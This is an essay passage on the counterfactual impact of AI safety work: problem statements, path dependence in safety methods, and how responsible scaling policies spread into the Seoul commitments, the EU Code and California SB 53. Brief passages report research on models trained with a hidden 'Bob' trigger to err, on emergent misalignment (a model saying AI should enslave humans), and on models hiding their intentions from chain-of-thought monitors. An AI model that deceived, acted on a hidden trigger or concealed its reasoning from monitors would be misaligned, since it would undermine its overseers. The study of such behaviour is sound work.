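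None of the 197 proposals solved the problem, and nobody has fully solved it since. ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so its researchers judged each proposal by trying to imagine a situation in which it would fail. This is much less convenient than running a benchmark. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues built something closer to a benchmark. They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question, then checked whether probes could recover the right answer from the models' internal activity. One group can define a problem and another can build a usable test for it years later.

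In a more recent example, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025 that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user made it misbehave on unrelated questions, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. They had found this by accident and named it emergent misalignment. By June, a team at OpenAI had linked the effect to particular patterns inside a model, and another group had reproduced it in much smaller models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues were still studying it a year later. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), they found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards.

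Follow-up was so quick partly because any group that could train a model could repeat the experiment. It is less clear that Betley and colleagues were hard to replace. About two weeks earlier, Laurène Vaugrante and colleagues had reported that models trained to deceive people on some topics also produced more toxic text. Their result was narrower and attracted less attention, but someone following it up might well have found the broader effect within months. Because so many people were already fine-tuning models, a surprising result like this was probably easier to reach independently than the theoretical work of 2019.

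### What it costs to redirect scientists

If a problem statement is valuable because it changes what people work on, its value depends on how hard it is to redirect them by other means. The best estimates come from NIH calls for grant applications for medical research on topics the agency has chosen. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, compared those topics with applicants' earlier work and concluded that even a small change of direction takes a substantial amount of money. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the study, in which moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

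In the 2024 lecture slides, Myers puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10 percent more expected funding gets scientists to accept a topic only about 1 percent less similar to their past work. Similarity mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

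Based on the 2018 figure, a problem statement that moved ten scientists by one standard deviation each would have the same effect as spending $10 million a year. But scientists respond mainly to topics close to their own, so a new problem statement will mostly attract people already working on similar topics, who are also the most likely to have found the problem themselves.

Redirected scientists don't seem to become less productive. Myers found that the targeted grants produced at least as many publications as ordinary ones, and that the changes of direction lasted. The evidence on quality is mixed. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) reviews evidence that work has less impact the further it is from its authors' past research, but notes other possible explanations, such as journals' preferences. *Become a better you* (2021) found that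 scientists who had moved further tended to have larger increases in citations from their earlier papers to their later ones. Neither pattern proves that moving caused the difference, since scientists choose when to move.

AI safety recruits many students, who have less to give up than established biomedical researchers. But *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who apply for a PhD in a new discipline are less likely to get in, and that those who enrol are less likely to graduate. A reference from someone who publishes in the new discipline appeared to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty. Newcomers attracted by a good problem statement may therefore also need someone established in the field to vouch for them.

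### When an early framing misleads

If changes of direction last, a mistaken problem statement can waste years of other people's work. Suppose a framing has a 70 percent chance of being sound and bringing a safeguard forward by 12 months, and a 30 percent chance of being wrong and delaying it by 24 months because researchers pursue the wrong question. The expected gain is 0.7 × 12 − 0.3 × 24, or only 1.2 months. If the chance of a mistake rises to 40 percent, the framing delays the safeguard by an average of 2.4 months.

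Hubinger and colleagues were trying to correct a mistake of this sort. They called talk of "optimization daemons" potentially misleading, because it came from discussions of evolution and encouraged people to think of the system as humanlike. Their own framing was also risky, because they defined an optimiser by its internal search. They admitted in a footnote that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent, unsafe goal. A researcher who took the definition literally might have spent years looking for a search process in networks that can pursue the wrong goal without one. The DeepMind team's looser definition removed that risk three years later.

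Parts of the 2016 list of five problems are now dated. Amodei and colleagues worried about agents that would take no account of a vase unless someone included it in the reward. Language models learn from human writing that people dislike broken vases, so general penalties for changing the environment are less central than they once seemed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases and argues for a wider framing that includes the people and institutions around a system. A 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had already added monitoring and the safety of a system's wider setting, such as protection against cyberattacks.

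Ord points out that correcting a field's course saves more effort the earlier it happens. By that reasoning, criticising a new problem statement may be as valuable as writing one. Dropping an assumption from a definition takes one good paper, but persuading researchers who have built careers on that assumption to change direction could take much longer.

### Whether a framing caused the work that followed

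Citations can't show whether a problem statement caused later research. Researchers often cite a famous paper in work they would have done anyway, and they may fail to cite a paper whose ideas reached them through someone else. Better evidence would compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the problem statement.

The 2016 agenda could provide such a comparison, because its authors had to leave some problems out. Suppose papers on side effects rose from 2 a year before the agenda to 20 a year afterwards, while papers on a similar but unlisted problem rose from 2 to 12. The agenda would then plausibly account for 8 of the 20. Even that would be too many if researchers had switched from the unlisted problem to side effects. The comparison also needs problems that looked equally promising in 2016, since the agenda's authors presumably chose the ones they expected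 to grow.

Particular details can show where an idea came from. Researchers who reached a problem independently are unlikely to choose the same odd example or make the same unnecessary assumption. The yellow gem is therefore good evidence of influence, while a mention of reward hacking is not. Dated drafts, grant applications and code would help show who had started on the problem before the framing appeared. If three groups already had drafts, publishing the framing probably sped up the work by a few months at most.

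Researchers could also collect evidence before they publish. Betley and colleagues gave other researchers a list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, which suggests that few people expected them. Someone about to publish a new problem statement could also ask whether anyone was already working on the problem, then check two years later what those people had produced. They would have to ask without giving the problem away, perhaps by hiding it in a list of twenty problems.

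## How early techniques become standards and norms

A safety method developed a few months before its rivals may shape practice for years if early adoption makes it harder to replace. Early users find its faults, build tools for it and train staff to use it. A later method must be enough better to justify switching, and by then rules may refer to the first one. Economists call this path dependence, because the outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones.

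### How a small lead can decide the outcome

The economist Brian Arthur modelled the process in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Suppose one AI developer a month chooses between safety methods A and B. Half of the developers are better suited to A and half to B, and they choose in random order. Each developer gets a benefit of 10 from the method that suits it better or 5 from the other, plus 2 for every developer already using the method it chooses.

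At first everyone picks the method that suits them. But once A is three users ahead, those extra users are worth 6 points, more than the 5 points that a developer suited to B loses by choosing A. From then on everybody chooses A. If a lead of N users settles the contest and A is now x users ahead, A's chance of winning is

(x + N) / 2N

If N is 3, a lead of two users raises A's chance from 50 percent to 83 percent. If the winner then remains the standard for ten years, a head start of about two months adds 40 months to A's expected time as the standard, raising it from 60 months to 100. If N is 30, the same lead raises A's chance only to 53 percent. An early start therefore matters most when users gain a lot from choosing what others have chosen and few have chosen yet.

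The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. In the 1860s and 1870s Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine to stop its type bars from jamming, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington completed the QWERTY layout. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, estimates that the United States had only about 5,000 such machines at the start of the 1880s. Later that decade, people developed touch typing on Remington's keyboard.

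David thinks three conditions then locked in the QWERTY layout. A typist's training had to match the machine's keyboard, each layout became cheaper to use as more people used it, and typists couldn't easily unlearn a layout. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted to the typists. By about 1905, even makers of machines with no type bars to jam offered QWERTY. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1932, and David cites US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

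### Why people often switch anyway

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute this history. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. Ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's speed advantage at 2 to 6 percent, which may not justify retraining.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three situations that people often confuse. A choice may last but do no harm, like the side of the road a country drives on. It may turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. Or people may stay with a worse option even though they know about a better one and would gain by switching together. Only the last is a mistake that somebody could have fixed, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare because someone can usually profit by fixing it. Suppose that switching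 together would bring each of 100 firms $10 million in benefits and cost each firm $4 million. The owner of the better method could pay those costs, charge each firm $7 million, and leave everyone better off.

Their main example is the video recorder. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977 RCA introduced a VHS machine that could record for four hours, twice as long as Sony's. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax, so Sony's head start had not secured the market.

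This objection is weaker for safety rules. Nobody owns the idea of a danger threshold, so nobody can make money by persuading companies to adopt a stricter one. Most of the people a stricter threshold would protect aren't customers of any AI company. A government can organise the switch instead, but only if it knows which rule is better and can resist the companies that prefer the old one.

### Two technical defaults

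RLHF meets some of David's conditions. After ChatGPT, developers built software for training reward models, hired firms to supply human ratings, and recruited people who knew the method. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, already used RLHF as its example of a safeguard.

But parts of the recipe proved easy to replace. Direct preference optimisation appeared in May 2023, and by July 2024 Meta was using it instead of reinforcement learning to adjust its Llama 3.1 models. The switch took little effort because the new method learns from the same human comparisons. Meta also kept a reward model to pick out good answers. The comparisons have therefore lasted better than the algorithm, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. If being first with RLHF had a lasting effect on how developers train models, it was probably to get them to collect such comparisons at all.

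A norm of keeping models' written reasoning useful for monitoring is younger and may be more fragile. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They warned that developers can spot misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, but could easily lose this ability. A model might learn to hide its intentions if training penalises bad thoughts, or developers might build models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. Korbak and colleagues urged developers to measure how useful the written reasoning is for monitoring, and to consider this when deciding how to train and release models.

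Timing could matter a great deal. While every leading model reasons in words, a company gives up little by keeping to the norm. But if one company builds its products around much cheaper reasoning that nobody can read, its rivals will have to drop the norm or lose customers. In 2026, OpenAI was still testing whether it could monitor the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra models, so the practice has lasted for at least a year. That is weak evidence that the appeal had an effect, because OpenAI had published its own warning against penalising bad thoughts four months before the appeal.

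### From a company's policy to state law

Safety policies offer a better test because each one has a date and we can compare it with the one before. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, which set out the safeguards it promised to have in place before building or releasing more dangerous models (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic also promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It credited the general idea to Christiano and ARC Evals, the group now called METR.

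A week later METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described what a good policy would contain: limits on dangerous capabilities, protective measures, tests, a planned response and ways for outsiders to check. METR hoped that companies' experience would be useful practice for later regulation. Under Anthropic's policy, the company judged its own models. The policy could instead have followed the example of drug regulation, where companies need a regulator's approval before they sell a new medicine.

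Britain took up the idea within weeks. In October the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine recommended practices, and included risk thresholds and preparations to pause. Six of the other eight came from promises that leading companies had made in July, before Anthropic's policy existed. The British version was stricter in places, for instance in recommending that companies inform the government when a model reaches a threshold.

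In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, to set thresholds above which they would consider risks intolerable, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The thresholds, the planned safeguards and the promise to stop all resemble those in the 2023 policies. But each company would set its own thresholds, with governments contributing "as appropriate". A single set of thresholds would have made it much easier to compare companies.

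The EU connected these frameworks to law in July 2025 with its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its AI Act already required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Code is a voluntary way to show they are doing so. Companies that sign it must write a framework, define tiers of risk, and proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting and specified four dangers that every signatory must consider, one of which is loss of control.

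According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for the AI Act and for laws in California and New York. But the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before Anthropic had published its policy. Europe would have had an AI law without that policy, though the rules for the most advanced models might have looked quite different.

*California SB 53* (September 2025) explicitly builds on frameworks that companies had already written. Its opening findings describe these frameworks as an "industry best practice" but add that not all developers report enough. The law therefore requires developers of the largest models to write, publish and follow a framework if their revenue is above $500 million a year. It lets each company set its own thresholds and doesn't require anyone to stop.

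A different law was quite possible. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill tracker LegiPlex includes annual independent audits in its summary of SB 53, but the final law only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors.

The same community worked on several of these texts, so their resemblance doesn't prove that the first one caused the rest. The sponsors of SB 53 included two AI safety advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. If Anthropic had never published a policy, such groups would probably have asked for some other rule.

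In February 2026 Anthropic released its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, had dropped its commitment to pause, the promise that began the chain. Version 3.0 lists recommendations for the whole industry separately from the company's own plans, and has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps that structure.

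METR had allowed for something like this in 2023. It suggested that a company might continue if rivals' models posed an unacceptable risk and the company had tried everything else, provided it said openly that continuing was no longer safe. Anthropic's original policy also had an exception, but only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had read the original policy as unconditional and called the change to a conditional one "massive".

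| Text | Who sets the thresholds? | Must the company stop if safeguards fall short? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | The company | Yes, except perhaps in an extreme emergency | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company, with outside advice | Yes, in extreme cases | No |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Each company, for dangers that the Code lists | Yes, if it judges the risk unacceptable | The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are law |
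| SB 53, 2025 | Each company | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's third policy, 2026 | The company | The earlier promise to pause is gone | Under SB 53, while it remains the company's policy |

Companies still publish frameworks, and California law now requires it. The promise to stop, which would have burdened companies most and might have prevented the most harm, has lasted less well.

### Developers outside the original circle

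OpenAI published a similar framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, which suggests that Anthropic's policy sped up the adoption of such frameworks by only a few months. But researchers from all three companies had already co-written a paper on testing models for extreme risks in May 2023. The frameworks therefore show that one group of safety-minded people could have replaced another, but they provide little evidence of what companies without such people would have done.

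Meta, Amazon, xAI and the South Korean company Naver had signed the Seoul commitments and published safety frameworks by early 2025. This shows that the norm could spread to companies that had played little part in creating it. However, they had promised two governments that they would publish by a certain date, and they had earlier frameworks to copy, so we can't infer that they would have invented the practice themselves.

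The Chinese company DeepSeek is a better test, since it wasn't one of the sixteen. It released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 without publishing a framework of this kind. The month before, it was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed a set of safety commitments through an industry alliance. These covered testing, data security and transparency, but set no thresholds at which a company would stop. They came after the Seoul summit, so they weren't fully independent of it, but they fit what happened elsewhere. Testing and disclosure help a company reassure customers and officials, and would probably have become common anyway, though later. A promise to give up a valuable model has no such commercial use, and seems to have depended much more on people who were worried about catastrophe.

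### When the first practice becomes the minimum

An early standard can also do harm if it is weak and people stop asking for a better one. Anthropic's first policy was probably the best of its time, but the think tank IAPS found in *Responsible Scaling* that it fell short on several important British recommendations. Other companies could set weaker standards. In August 2025, xAI set itself the standard that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Under SB 53, a company that writes an easy threshold into its framework has to meet only that threshold, and it can lower the threshold later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

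Standards like these may spread. CSET called the safety chapter of the EU Code a "minimum standard of practice" that might influence expectations around the world. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A state that copies it gets rules sooner than by starting from nothing, but those rules also lack audits and a duty to stop.

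The value of a weak early rule depends on how long it delays a stronger one. Suppose a weak rule cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points a year from 2026. Without it, a strong rule would arrive in 2028 and cut the risk by 0.5 points a year. The weak rule gains 0.4 points by 2028. Each year it then delays the strong rule loses 0.3 points, so a delay of more than 16 months does net harm. If officials learn from the weak rule and adopt the strong one before 2028, the gain by 2028 is more than 0.4 points.

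In October 2023, METR edited its description of responsible scaling policies after readers worried that people would treat them as a substitute for regulation, and wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. SB 53 partly guards against going out of date by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of the models and companies the law covers. But that review doesn't have to consider whether companies' thresholds are strict enough, and weak practices are most likely to persist in those thresholds.

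### A world without an early safety movement

An essay from 2025 imagines how AI might have developed if nobody had taken human-level AI seriously outside science fiction. Yudkowsky never speaks to Bostrom or to the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, and the companies founded with safety in mind don't exist. Language models arrive quietly as a cloud service for back offices. When they cause harm, companies add dashboards and templates instead of asking what the models are trying to do. Developers realize late how valuable much larger models are, then catch up very fast, and by 2028 people are handing control to systems that nobody knows how to align.

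The essay's author admits that a story isn't evidence, but we can test some of its assumptions. The story assumes that companies would hardly bother to train models on human preferences because it costs too much. That looks doubtful, since Böhm and colleagues were doing it for news summaries in 2019, and InstructGPT's extra training cost little compared with GPT-3's. The story also assumes that nobody would notice for years how well larger models work, but researchers at Baidu had already shown in 2017 that errors fall predictably as models and datasets grow.

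The fast ending also depends on luck that has little to do with whether anyone worried about AI safety. In the story, the Dutch company ASML licenses its chip-making technology to several other firms around the time of the pandemic, so chips are plentiful when developers finally want them. Without those licenses, progress after a late start might have been slower instead of sudden.

The essay also removes too many people. Besides removing one movement, it assumes that prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become concerned. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want, and I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965. Someone would probably have returned to those worries once chatbots could hold a conversation.

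One commenter thought that a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much like ours, with AI progress perhaps six months to a year behind and less work on alignment. The essay's author replied that this underrates founders, and that companies which began with safety in mind still behave very differently from those which didn't. The record of safety policies supports part of each position. Governments would have regulated AI anyway, and companies would have tested their models. But the first public promise to pause came from a company founded by people worried about catastrophe, and the idea came from a nonprofit founded by people with the same worry.
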